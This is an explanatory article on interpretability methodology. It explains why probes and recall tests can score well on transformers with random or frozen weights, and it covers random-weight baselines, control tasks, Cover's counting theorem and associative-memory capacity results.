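# Random-weight baselines for probing and recall claims in partially frozen networks

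## Probes, recall tests and partly frozen networks

A neural network computes its output using adjustable numbers called weights, which start at random values and change during training to improve the output. Researchers often use one of two measurements to find out what a network has learned. A probe is a small, separately trained model that predicts some property of the input from the network's internal activity. A recall test counts how many associations, such as countries and their capitals, the network returns correctly. Both can give high scores on a network that still has some or all of its random starting weights. A random-weight baseline repeats the measurement with random values in place of the learned ones to show how high the score would be without learning.

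### The parts of a transformer

Most of the relevant experiments use transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters) and predicts the next token. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) describes this computation step by step.

The network begins with the token embeddings, a table that holds one vector of *d* numbers for each token in the vocabulary. It looks up the vector for each token and adds a second vector that marks the token's position in the text. The sum is the start of the residual stream, a vector at each position to which every later layer adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream at any depth as the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. The embedding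 therefore remains a term in the sum at every layer, whether or not the layers are trained.

Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer contains one or more heads, and each head has four weight matrices, Q, K, V and O. At position *t*, with residual stream xₜ, the head computes a query vector Qxₜ. It also computes a key vector Kxₛ and a value vector Vxₛ for each position *s* up to and including *t*. The dot product of the query and each key gives that position a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head averages the value vectors using these weights, and O maps the average back into the stream. Q and K therefore determine which positions the information comes from, while V and O determine what information the head moves. A head "attends" to a position when it gives that position a large weight.

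Feed-forward layers work on each position separately. The standard form computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the stream at that position and σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. Barez and colleagues associate these layers with retrieving factual knowledge, and attention with routing.

The final step is the unembedding, a matrix with one output vector per token. The dot product of the final stream with each output vector gives that token's score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The unembedding is the network's own readout, the last mapping from internal activity to an answer. A probe is an additional readout that a researcher attaches from outside.

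### Random starting values and freezing

Before training, a program fills the weight matrices with random numbers, usually drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) uses a standard deviation of 0.02 for most matrices. Training then works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the prediction error, and moves the weight slightly in that direction.

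Freezing a component means leaving its weights out of the training updates. The component still takes part in every computation, and the error signal still passes through it to the components below. The trained parts can therefore adapt to a frozen random matrix. The experiments discussed here mostly freeze weights at their random starting values, though engineers also freeze pretrained weights, for example when they fit a probe to a finished network.

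Researchers freeze parts of a network for different reasons. When all components train together, it is hard to tell what each one contributes, so Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) freeze them selectively in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*. One of their variants freezes the query and key matrices, and another freezes the feed-forward layers. Zhong and Andreas go further and train only the embeddings and the unembedding. Bietti and colleagues instead freeze the embeddings, the unembedding and several of the value and output matrices in a two-layer network, which leaves few enough trainable matrices to follow what each one learns.

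A component with frozen weights can still change its behaviour. When Dong and colleagues freeze the Q and K matrices, the vectors entering them still change as the rest of the network learns. The attention weights therefore change too, and they still depend on the text. To rule this out, the researchers also built MixiT, which replaces the computed attention weights with a fixed random pattern that is the same for every text. "Random attention" can refer to either arrangement, but the network's abilities differ a good deal between the two.

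### The induction head

Much of the work on recall concerns the induction head, a small mechanism that predicts the next token by copying whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. For example, if a text mentions Marta Keller and the name Marta appears again later, the induction head predicts Keller. This mechanism needs two attention layers.

In the first layer, a head at "Keller" attends to the previous position and copies a transformed version of the "Marta" vector into the stream, so the "Keller" position now holds information about both names. In the second layer, the query from the later "Marta" matches the key at "Keller" because that key contains the copied "Marta", and the head copies "Keller" to the output. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes this second step as comparing the current token with the token before each earlier position. One layer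 is not enough because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, "Keller" and the second "Marta" share no information at the start.

Ordinary attention heads learn this mechanism during training. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) divides it into five computations: attending to the previous token; copying it; routing the right parts of the residual stream into the second head's queries, keys and values; matching; and copying the result to the output. This division is useful for thinking about frozen networks because the steps rely on different matrices. Matching depends on Q and K, and copying depends on V and O, so freezing one pair puts a particular step at risk and leaves the others free to adjust.

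### What a probe measures

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the general set-up. A researcher runs a trained network *f* on labelled inputs, records its activity at a chosen layer, and trains a classifier *g*, the probe, to predict the labels from that activity. The labels might be parts of speech, sentence length or the sentiment of a review. The network stays unchanged, and the score is the probe's accuracy, normally on examples not used to train it. The simplest probe is linear and computes softmax(Wh + b), where h is the recorded activity and the researcher fits only W and b. More elaborate probes add one or more nonlinear layers.

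If the classifier does well, researchers usually conclude that the network has learned information relevant to the property. Belinkov objects that the score depends on the probe, the labelled data used to train the probe, the network, and the network's own training data. He gives the example of an accuracy of 87.8 per cent, which cannot be judged high or low without something to compare it with.

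Even a well-controlled probe has another limit. Barez and colleagues stress that high accuracy shows that a property can be decoded from the activity, but not whether later layers use it.

### Three kinds of recall test

"Recall" covers measurements that have little in common apart from the name.

Recall from the weights means producing an association that the prompt does not contain. To complete "The capital of Peru is", for example, a network must have stored the fact during training. For a cleaner test of recall, Zhong and Andreas generate a random table that assigns a number from 1 to 512 to every pair of numbers in the same range. The table has 262,144 entries of 9 bits each, and no rule connects them, so a network can only memorise them. A frozen layer cannot hold any of these entries, because its weights were drawn without reference to the table. The network must therefore have learned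 any entry it returns correctly through its trainable weights.

In tests of recall from the prompt, the text contains both the question and the association needed to answer it. In the needle-in-a-haystack task, the prompt alternates markers and values, then repeats one marker, and the correct answer is the value that followed it earlier. Each prompt uses new pairs, so remembering pairs from earlier prompts doesn't help. The network has to find the marker's earlier occurrence and copy the value after it, which an induction head can do. Good performance on this task is weak evidence of memory for facts, and vice versa.

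The remaining test measures recall in a single weight matrix. Bietti and colleagues treat a matrix as an associative memory, which stores pairs of vectors (u, v) as a sum of outer products, W = v₁u₁ᵀ + v₂u₂ᵀ + … . Multiplying W by u₁ gives v₁(u₁·u₁) + v₂(u₂·u₁) + … . If the input vectors have length close to one and are nearly perpendicular, the first term is close to v₁ and the others are close to zero. For each input vector u, the test computes Wu and takes its dot product with every candidate output vector. The recall score is the share of pairs for which the intended partner gives the largest dot product.

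Bietti and colleagues call this measurement a memory recall probe, although it trains nothing. The candidate vectors are given in advance, and a fixed rule chooses among them. An ordinary probe, by contrast, trains a readout on the right answers. A random matrix should score no better than chance under the fixed rule, since nothing ties its output for u to the particular vector v. But its outputs for different inputs still differ, so with enough dimensions a trained readout can learn which output goes with which answer, and the same matrix can score well.

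### Where a high score can come from

A probe that labels nearly every word in a text with its correct part of speech may owe some of its accuracy to its own training. If the network's activity reveals which word is present, the probe can memorise from its training examples that "table" is usually a noun and "the" always an article. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, make the general point that a sufficiently flexible probe with enough examples can learn any task from activity that preserves the whole input.

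The input and the untrained architecture may account for another part of a probe's accuracy. Word identity alone predicts part of speech well, and the residual stream carries it to later layers. Random attention layers also mix in some information about neighbouring words, so even an untrained network's activations vary with context.

Finally, during training the network may have come to distinguish "book" the noun from "book" the verb, and to represent them in a way that a simple probe can separate. Only this explanation supports the usual claim that the network has *learned* the property.

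These contributions cannot simply be added together, because the probe's contribution depends on the input and the architecture. A probe can memorise a label for each word only if the network's activity differs between words.

Recall tests have the same difficulty in other forms. The version of needle-in-a-haystack that Dong and colleagues use has 127 possible values and at most 30 pairs in a prompt. A blind guess succeeds about once in 127 attempts, but a network that copied a random value from the prompt, without matching markers, would succeed at least once in 30. In recall from the weights, a trained unembedding may hold the associations while the frozen layers beneath it only pass on which key was requested.

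### Three comparisons that answer different questions

Researchers have three ways of separating these contributions, and discussions often treat them as interchangeable "random baselines". They randomise different things.

| Comparison | What changes | What stays the same | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels on the same network | The labels | The network's weights, the input, the type of probe | What the probe can learn by memorising |
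| Random weights under the same probe | The network's weights | The architecture, the input, the labels, the type of probe | What the input, the untrained architecture and the probe achieve without the learned weights |
| Retraining with parts frozen at random values | Which weights training can alter | The task and the rest of the architecture | Whether the task requires learned values in the frozen part |

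Hewitt and Liang's control task assigns each word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. If a probe fails on these labels but succeeds on the real ones, it has probably not succeeded by memorising. But both tests use the trained network, so comparing them cannot show whether the real labels were just as easy to predict from the network before training.

A random-weight baseline uses the same type of classifier and the same fitting procedure on a network with randomised weights. The researcher has to fit the classifier afresh, because there is no reason to expect one fitted to the trained network's activity to work on another network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should measure the trained network's margin over this baseline. A margin over guessing combines what the network computes with what was already in the input. The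 margin over the random-weight baseline also depends on which weights the researcher randomises. If these include the embeddings, the margin includes anything that training put into them. If the researcher keeps the learned embeddings and randomises only the layers above them, the margin covers those layers alone.

Retraining produces a new network, so its results are the easiest of the three to over-interpret. Because the trained parts adapt to the frozen ones, success shows that a network *can* solve the task without learned values in the frozen parts, but not that an ordinarily trained network doesn't use the corresponding component. Zhong and Andreas go further and conclude from the success of embedding-only training that the random layers already perform the task, given the right encoding of inputs and outputs. That is reasonable for a procedure such as addition, but it cannot extend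 to their random table of numbers, where, as they note, the embeddings have to specify the whole function.

Failure after freezing is also ambiguous, because the task may need learned values in the frozen component or the network may have too few trainable weights left. A matched frozen baseline avoids the second possibility by comparing two systems that have the same trainable parameters and differ only in whether their frozen layers are pretrained or random.

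## Why random weights can support high accuracy

Random weights can support high accuracy because a random layer keeps different inputs distinct, and a trained readout with enough weights can then map each input to any answer. To see both effects, suppose each token in a vocabulary of 65 has a random vector of 128 numbers, and an arbitrary list pairs each token with a different token as its answer. Bietti and colleagues used these sizes in their experiments, where the 65 tokens were the characters in a small collection of Shakespeare's text.

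### Random vectors are nearly perpendicular

Suppose a program draws each of the *d* coordinates of a vector from a bell curve with mean zero and variance 1/*d*. The vector's squared length is a sum of *d* squares that average 1/*d* each, so it is close to 1.

The dot product of two such vectors is a sum of *d* products. Each product averages zero because its two factors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. Each product has variance 1/d², so the sum has variance d × 1/d² = 1/d, and the dot product is typically about 1/√d in size.

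With 128 dimensions, 1/√d is 0.088, a dot product that corresponds to an angle of about 85 degrees. The 65 tokens form 2,080 pairs, and the most closely aligned pair typically has a dot product of only about 0.3, or an angle of a little over 70 degrees. At most 128 vectors can be exactly perpendicular to one another in this space, but thousands can be nearly perpendicular.

### What random layers do to their inputs

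The vectors then pass through a random 128 × 128 matrix W₀, whose entries also have variance 1/128. Each coordinate of W₀u is a new random sum with variance |u|²/128, so the squared length of W₀u still averages |u|². The same is true of the difference between two inputs, because W₀u − W₀u′ = W₀(u − u′). Squared distances therefore stay the same on average. Individual squared distances typically change by √(2/128), or about 12.5 per cent, so the distances themselves change by about 6 per cent.

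Bietti and colleagues describe multiplying a token vector u by W₀ as a remapping, because W₀u is nearly perpendicular to u and to all the other token vectors. The 65 tokens get new vectors that are about as well separated as the old ones.

Real networks also have nonlinear steps. *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights* (Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein, 2015) studies layers that multiply by a random matrix and then set negative numbers to zero. It proves that such a layer roughly preserves the geometry of its inputs, and that a suitable procedure can recover an input from the output with an error that shrinks as the layer widens. The proofs assume that the inputs lie on a set whose dimension is low compared with the layer's width.

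The nonlinear step pulls inputs closer together, and the effect builds up with depth. The angle between two perpendicular inputs falls to about 71 degrees after one such layer, 60 after two and 47 after four. A transformer's residual stream counteracts this by carrying the original embedding to every layer.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result for transformers in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. They showed that a randomly initialised decoder-only transformer, the kind that predicts the next token, gives different prompts different final states with probability one. The proof treats the squared distance between the final states of two prompts as a function of the weights. Because every component of the network is real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set that a random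 draw has probability zero of hitting. The researchers rule out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different final states.

The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a finite prompt length, weights drawn from a continuous distribution and smooth activation functions, so it doesn't cover ReLU. It also treats weights and activations as exact real numbers, but actual models use finite precision, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) points out. Nikolaou and colleagues made billions of comparisons across six trained language models and found no two prompts with the same state. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) extends the random-weight result to the intermediate layers.

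If every prompt has its own final state, that state determines every property of the prompt, from its first word to whether it is true. In this sense, even an untrained network's activity "contains" all of that information. Nikolaou and colleagues also proved that ordinary gradient descent keeps the final states distinct, so their distinctness can't be used to tell a trained network from an untrained one. The two can still differ in how complex a readout must be to extract the information and how many examples it needs.

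### One random matrix under two readouts

In the 65-token example, let uᵢ be the input vector for token *i* and vᵢ the vector for its answer. W₀ stays at its random values. The fixed readout picks the answer vector that has the largest dot product with W₀uᵢ.

The program drew the answer vectors independently of W₀ and uᵢ, so all 65 scores follow the same distribution and each answer has a 1-in-65 chance of scoring highest. The matrix therefore recalls one of the 65 associations on average, or 1.5 per cent. Roughly 37 per cent of random matrices recall nothing, and about 2 per cent recall four or more associations, so averaging over several draws gives a more reliable chance level than a single draw.

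For the trained readout, the output for token *i* is hᵢ = W₀uᵢ. The 65 outputs are linearly independent with probability one, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The first *k* token vectors span a space of *k* dimensions, and as long as *k* is below 128, the next random vector has probability zero of lying in that space, so it adds a dimension. A square random matrix is invertible with probability one, so multiplying by W₀ preserves the independence.

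Now put the outputs side by side as the columns of a matrix H, with 128 rows and 65 columns. Because the columns are independent, HᵀH has an inverse, and one can compute

A = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ.

Multiplying gives AH = I, the identity matrix, so row *i* of A produces 1 for token *i* and 0 for every other token. Assigning each row *i* to the answer for token *i* makes the readout return all 65 answers correctly. In practice, researchers fit the readout by gradient descent. For a linear readout followed by softmax, the error has no suboptimal local minima, so enough training also leads to full recall.

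This calculation uses the list of pairs only at the end, to assign each row its answer. If all the answers were shuffled, reordering the rows of A would give 65 out of 65 again, with W₀ unchanged. The readout's 8,320 weights hold all the associations. W₀ only keeps the tokens distinguishable, which the original token vectors already did.

### Cover's counting theorem

The same reasoning extends to more inputs than dimensions, where a linear readout can produce some sets of answers but not others. Consider a readout that answers a yes-or-no question. It draws a flat boundary through the space and puts "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many labellings of N points in *d* dimensions such a boundary can produce. He assumed that the boundary passes through the origin and that the points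 are in general position, meaning that every group of *d* points is linearly independent. The count is then

C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)],

out of 2ᴺ possible labellings. Here (N−1 choose k) is the number of ways to pick *k* items from N−1.

The derivation adds one point at a time. Each labelling of the first N points that a boundary can produce extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways exactly when some boundary for that labelling can pass through the new point, because a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so C(N, d−1) labellings extend in both ways. This gives C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1), and applying the rule repeatedly produces the formula.

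If *N* is no larger than *d*, the sum includes all the terms, so a boundary exists for every labelling. At *N* = 2*d*, the sum includes the lower half of the terms, so a boundary exists for exactly half of the labellings. Cover therefore put the capacity of a linear readout at two patterns per adjustable weight.

With 128 dimensions, a linear readout can produce every one of the 2⁶⁵ possible yes-or-no labellings of 65 tokens. At 256 tokens it can produce half of the possible labellings, and the share falls sharply around that point. By the approximation in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, it can produce about 99 per cent of labellings at 220 tokens but only about half of one per cent at 300.

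The formula depends only on N and *d*, so vectors from a trained network and vectors from a random one allow the same number of labellings, provided that both sets are in general position. Random vectors with independent Gaussian coordinates meet this condition with probability one, a fact that *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) uses.

Vectors computed from real data are often not in general position. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) notes that general position usually fails when data concentrate on low-dimensional structures. It splits such data into components and proves that the half-way point is twice the smallest number of dimensions that any component spans. If a network's activity stayed within a flat 20-dimensional part of a 128-dimensional space, for example, the half-way point would fall from 256 inputs to 40. A trained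 network that compresses its activity in this way could therefore support less memorisation than the same network with its random starting weights, and do worse on a task that rewards pure memorisation.

### Why recall differs from ordinary probing

Cover's report also explains why researchers score probes on examples that were not used to fit them. He called a new point ambiguous if two boundaries can both fit all the training labels but put the point on opposite sides.

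With 65 training points in 128 dimensions, every new point in general position is ambiguous, whatever the training labels are. In high dimensions, a new point remains almost certain to be ambiguous until the number of training points reaches twice the number of dimensions. The probability then falls slowly, to about one third at four times the number of dimensions. Cover's calculation treats every separable labelling as equally likely. With real properties, though, similar inputs tend to share a label, and a probe can use this regularity to do well on new examples. Its ability to fit the training examples doesn't by itself raise the held-out score.

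A recall test for arbitrary pairs can't use held-out pairs to rule out memorisation by the readout. No rule connects the pairs, so a readout fitted to 52 of the 65 tokens would fail on the other 13, however well it had memorised the first 52. The test has to use the training pairs, so anything the readout memorises counts towards the score.

The readout has more than enough capacity to store the answers itself. Naming one of 65 answers takes about 6 bits, so the complete list takes about 390 bits, less than one bit for every 20 of the readout's weights. Full recall through a trained readout of this size is therefore not evidence that the matrix beneath it has stored anything.

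Some recall tests use new prompts, for example by surrounding a familiar token with different irrelevant ones while keeping the correct answer the same. Success shows that the network can find the relevant token in unfamiliar surroundings, but because the association itself was in the training data, it doesn't show where the network stores that association.

### Storing the pairs in the matrix

A matrix can also pass the test with the fixed readout if it has the right contents. In the outer-product memory W = v₁u₁ᵀ + … + v₆₅u₆₅ᵀ, the score of candidate answer *j* for input *i* is a sum over all the stored pairs *k*:

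vⱼᵀWuᵢ = Σₖ (vⱼ·vₖ)(uₖ·uᵢ).

For the correct answer, *j* = *i*, and the signal is the term with *k* = *i*. This term is the product of two squared lengths close to 1, so it is about 1. The other 64 terms are each the product of two small dot products, and they largely cancel.

For a wrong answer, no term is large. The term with *k* = *i* contains one squared length and one dot product between different answers, so its variance is about 1/128. The term with *k* = *j* contains one squared length and one dot product between different inputs, and its variance is also about 1/128. Each of the remaining 63 terms multiplies two dot products and has variance 1/128². The typical size of a wrong score is therefore

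√(2/128 + 63/128²) ≈ 0.14.

The readout compares the correct answer's score with the scores of 64 wrong answers, the highest of which typically reaches about 0.33 because of interference. The correct answer's score also varies, mainly because random vectors differ somewhat in length, but it rarely falls that low. The memory therefore returns all 65 answers correctly in most random draws and nearly all of them in the rest.

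| Matrix | Readout | Associations recalled, out of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Fixed | About 1 |
| Random | Trained, linear | 65 |
| Outer-product memory | Fixed | 65 or nearly so |

The second and third rows have almost the same score, but the associations are stored in the readout when it is trained and can only be in the matrix when the readout is fixed.

Training can produce an outer-product memory that nobody constructed by hand. Bietti and colleagues showed that when the input and output vectors stay fixed, each gradient step adds a weighted sum of outer products to the matrix. After training, the matrix is the sum of a scaled copy of its random starting values and the accumulated outer products. In high dimensions, the random part contributes scores close to zero, so it interferes little with the learned memory.

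### How much a network with random parts can store

The interference calculation also gives a rough estimate of capacity. With N pairs, the typical wrong score is about √(2/d + N/d²), which stays below 1 as long as N is well below d² (16,384 for 128 dimensions). The practical limit is lower because the correct score has to beat the highest of the N−1 wrong scores, which grows slowly with N. With 1,000 pairs, the typical wrong score is about 0.28 and the highest is typically about 0.9, so errors become common.

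Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved rigorous versions of this kind of estimate in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*. They draw the input and output vectors at random from the unit sphere, keep them fixed, and use the fixed readout that picks the highest score. If no two inputs share an answer, and d² exceeds N by a factor that grows only as a power of log N, then with high probability the outer-product memory recalls all N associations. This memory is a matrix with d² entries, so the number of associations it can store grows almost in proportion to the number of weights.

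This result depends on the vectors being only nearly perpendicular. If every token's vector were exactly perpendicular to the rest, there could be only *d* tokens. Random vectors allow many more than *d*, but they interfere with each other somewhat.

The condition that no two inputs share an answer also matters. If *c* inputs share a wrong answer, the score for that answer includes *c* interference terms of size 1/√d, which add up to about √(c/d) and can match the signal once *c* is close to *d*. Nichani and colleagues note that capacity can then be as low as *d*. The theorem therefore suits a list of countries and their capitals much better than a list of countries and their continents, where many countries share an answer.

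In one version of the theorem, the memory is a product UVᵀ, where U and V each have d rows and m columns, and V is frozen at its random starting values. A single gradient step on U, using a simple training objective, then stores N associations if m × d exceeds N by a similar logarithmic factor. Capacity therefore still grows almost in proportion to the total number of weights, even though training changes only half of them.

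Nichani and colleagues obtained the same m × d rule for a feed-forward layer with *m* hidden units. Their proof sketch starts from random features, the outputs of a frozen random layer, and constructs only the second matrix. For technical reasons, the full proof instead uses the neural tangent kernel, which describes small changes to the weights around their random starting values. The theorem therefore establishes the capacity of the whole layer, but it doesn't prove that a layer with a frozen first matrix can match it.

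They also proved that if N answers are independent and equally likely to be any of M tokens, a model needs at least N × log₂M bits to predict them all with certainty. Frozen random weights hold none of this information, so freezing part of a network leaves fewer weights to store the same amount.

A similar argument works for attention layers. In *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers*, Dana, Pydi and Chevaleyre (2025) proved that a transformer with one attention layer can memorise H × dₕ + d associations between token sequences and next tokens, where H is the number of heads and dₕ the dimension of each head. They solve a system of linear equations for the output matrix, much as A solved the 65-token example. The rest of the layer only has to make its results for different sequences linearly independent. The theorem shows that suitable query and key matrices and embeddings exist, but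 not that a random draw will supply them.

Dana and colleagues trained such networks to memorise a next token for every pair of tokens from a vocabulary of 50, which makes 2,500 associations. A network with 20 heads of dimension 10 and embeddings of dimension 10 has a guaranteed capacity of 210 associations, which gives an accuracy of about 10 per cent when random guesses on the rest are included. The trained networks' accuracy grew much faster with the number of heads than this guaranteed minimum. The formula therefore gives a lower bound on how much an attention layer can memorise, but does not predict the maximum well.

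### Learning to recall through a frozen random layer

These capacity results mostly show that suitable weights exist. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (Vural, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) studies when gradient descent finds such weights from a limited number of examples. Each example is a sequence of L random tokens, one of which, at a random position, carries a special marker vector. The network has to find the marked token and recall its partner from a fixed one-to-one list.

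The network has one attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer with *m* hidden units. The token vectors and the first feed-forward matrix keep their random values. Three gradient steps train only the combined query-key matrix and the second feed-forward matrix, both of which start at zero. In the first step, while attention is still uniform, the second feed-forward matrix learns a rough version of the associations. In the second step, the query-key matrix learns the marker from these rough associations. With attention now on the marked token, the third step stores the associations again with much less noise.

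For a vocabulary of N tokens and *n* training examples, Vural and colleagues proved that accuracy approaches 100 per cent as the vocabulary grows if the signal for the marker exceeds several sources of noise. One source is the random first feed-forward matrix. When it is the main obstacle, the condition is, up to logarithmic factors,

n × d × √m ≳ N × L².

The quantities multiply, so more examples can make up for fewer dimensions, and a wider layer can make up for a shortage of either. If the sequence length doubles, the product on the left-hand side must be four times as large. In other regimes a different source of noise dominates and the exponents change, but sample size, dimension and sequence length still combine by multiplication.

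The theorem rests on a long list of assumptions:

- The token vectors and the marker are independent and Gaussian, and the marker is in place before training starts.
- Sequences are shorter than the vocabulary is large, and the number of examples lies between about N log N and N × L.
- The network has enough capacity in principle, which requires m × d to be at least about N, along with a minimum embedding dimension that depends on the activation function.
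- The activation function is a polynomial whose value, slope and curvature at zero are all non-zero.
- The first learning rate is small and the later ones are large.

Vural and colleagues suspect that longer training would make some of the conditions on the activation function unnecessary. They also proved that methods that use only noisy versions of certain statistics of the initial attention outputs fail if *n* is below roughly N × min(1, L/d²). This lower limit doesn't match the sufficient condition, so the exact requirement is still unknown.

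Their experiments broadly agree with the predicted scaling. In a simpler network without the feed-forward layer, with sequence length about equal to vocabulary size, the number of parameters needed grew as the vocabulary size to the power 2.02. With more training examples (N¹·⁵ instead of N log N), the exponent fell to 1.42, compared with a predicted 1.32. The researchers fitted these exponents to the smallest dimensions that reached only 10 to 15 per cent accuracy, so they describe the onset of learning rather than near-perfect recall. When they trained the simpler network for 16 passes through the data with a standard optimiser, its capacity came close to the optimum. Larger samples and shorter sequences still helped, though the exponents changed.

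Because of the multiplication, a partly frozen network that fails on long sequences may need only more examples or a wider layer. Vural and colleagues didn't compare their network with one that also trains the first feed-forward matrix, and their theorem doesn't quantify any disadvantage of freezing it.

### Token position without positional embeddings

The random layers in the recall examples only preserve differences that the token vectors already contain. An untrained transformer can also add information. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2023) showed that such a transformer can mark each token's position even without positional embeddings.

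The effect comes from the causal mask, the rule that each position may attend only to itself and earlier positions. Chi and colleagues analysed a network with 768 dimensions, 12 heads and random weights with a standard deviation σ of 0.02. With weights this small, all the attention scores are close to zero, and softmax gives nearly equal weight to every available position. The head at position *t* therefore computes a plain average of *t* value vectors. An average of *t* independent random vectors has a variance proportional to 1/t, and after the output matrix the variance of each coordinate is

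d²σ⁴/t ≈ 0.094/t.

The residual stream adds this average to the token's own vector, whose coordinates have a variance of 0.0004. At the first position, the attention output has more than 200 times the variance of the token's vector, but by position 512 it has less than half the variance of the token's vector. The next normalisation layer removes the sum's overall scale. Chi and colleagues showed that the variances of individual coordinates still depend on position, and a classifier can use this dependence to infer position.

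In one test, random vectors were fed into a frozen random transformer, and a small nonlinear probe was trained to predict each position in sequences of 512. Always guessing the middle gives an average error of 128 positions. The probe did better, and it improved with more random layers. Because the input vectors were random and new, the probe could not have learned positions from the order of familiar words.

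The probe converts variance into position, but the variance comes from the architecture. In BERT, where all tokens can attend to one another, every position would average the same number of vectors, so the variance would be equal everywhere and a probe could not use it to determine position. Two untrained networks with the same kinds of layers can therefore give different baselines for the same property if, for example, their attention masks differ.

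The signal also weakens along the sequence. The variance halves between the first and second positions but changes by only 0.2 per cent between positions 500 and 501, so late positions are harder to tell apart. The derivation assumes that input vectors are different and random, but words in real text repeat. Chi and colleagues therefore also examined a fully trained model without positional embeddings. Its lowest layer followed the predicted pattern closely, while the higher layers departed from it.

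## Control tasks and what the probe can learn by itself

Ordinary text repeats its words, unlike the random vectors in Chi and colleagues' test, so a probe can score well on new sentences by memorising an answer for each word. A control task measures how well the probe can do this memorising.

### A random tag for each word

Hewitt and Liang used the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences in which every word has one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For each distinct word, or word type, they drew one tag at random, with common tags more likely than rare ones. If they drew the past-tense verb tag for "table", the word has that tag in every training and evaluation sentence.

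They then trained two probes of the same design on the same activity, one with the real tags and one with the random tags, and scored both on sentences outside the training data:

selectivity = accuracy on the real tags − accuracy on the random tags.

To predict a random tag, a probe has to identify the word from the activity and reproduce the tag it learned for that word. Grammar and context don't help. Even a probe with unlimited memory can't reach 100 per cent accuracy, because some words in the evaluation sentences don't appear in the training sentences.

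The activity came from the first layer of ELMo, a pretrained language model whose recurrent layers process a sentence one word at a time. Hewitt and Liang compared a linear probe with probes that had one or two hidden layers. They also tried much smaller versions, limiting each hidden layer to 10 units and the linear probe's weight matrix to rank 10.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
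|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers, 10 units each | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

The three full-size probes score almost the same on the real tags, but the multilayer probes are more than 20 points ahead of the linear one on the random tags. The linear probe's 71.2 per cent on the random tags is still high, partly because the score counts occurrences rather than distinct words, so memorising the most common words raises it substantially.

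The control task measures how much a probe can memorise when it has no other way to succeed. The same probe may have memorised much less on the real tags, so a selectivity of 26.0 doesn't mean that ELMo contributed 26 of the 97.2 points and memorisation the rest. When selectivity is low, the cause of a high score is therefore uncertain, and the network may still have the property.

### Hidden size, training data and weight decay

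Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the one-layer probe's accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 12.2 points on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang concluded that probes with hundreds of hidden units are needlessly large for this task.

Training on fewer sentences (4,000 or 400 instead of the full 39,832) also raised selectivity for part-of-speech tagging. The researchers took this as a sign that a probe needs fewer examples to learn parts of speech than to memorise random tags. Part of the effect is automatic, though, because a smaller training set contains fewer of the words in the evaluation sentences, and a probe can only guess the random tag of a word that wasn't in its training data.

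Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, worked too, but only within a narrow range of settings. It helped most on a second task, dependency edge prediction, in which the probe finds the word that each word depends on grammatically. The control version randomly assigns each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3 per cent on the real task and 93.0 on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. With weight decay of 0.1, selectivity rose to 6.2 and accuracy on the real task fell by 1.8 points. Three rules are probably easier to memorise than 45 tags, so selectivities from the two tasks are not directly comparable.

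Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to regularize probes at the time. A dropout rate of 0.4 slightly lowered the selectivity of both multilayer part-of-speech probes. Stopping training early made little difference to part-of-speech tagging.

Hewitt and Liang also looked at the full-size probes' mistakes. The one-layer probe often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe usually got such words right. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe combined two separate cues, the plural ending and the word's use in a name, into a category that ELMo itself may not represent.

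### Why labels shuffled example by example always give chance

The random tags are useful because they carry over from the training sentences to the evaluation sentences. Many later studies instead shuffle the labels across individual examples, so two occurrences of the same word can have different labels. These studies report that the probe falls to chance on held-out examples.

Every probe must do so, on average. Suppose that a held-out label Y is independent of both the activity and the training data. The probability that the prediction Ŷ is correct is then

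P(Ŷ = Y) = Σₖ P(Ŷ = k) × P(Y = k).

With two equally common labels, this score is ½ regardless of what the probe predicts. A lookup table that has memorised the whole training set and a rule that always answers "yes" both score ½, so the score can't be used to infer the probe's capacity.

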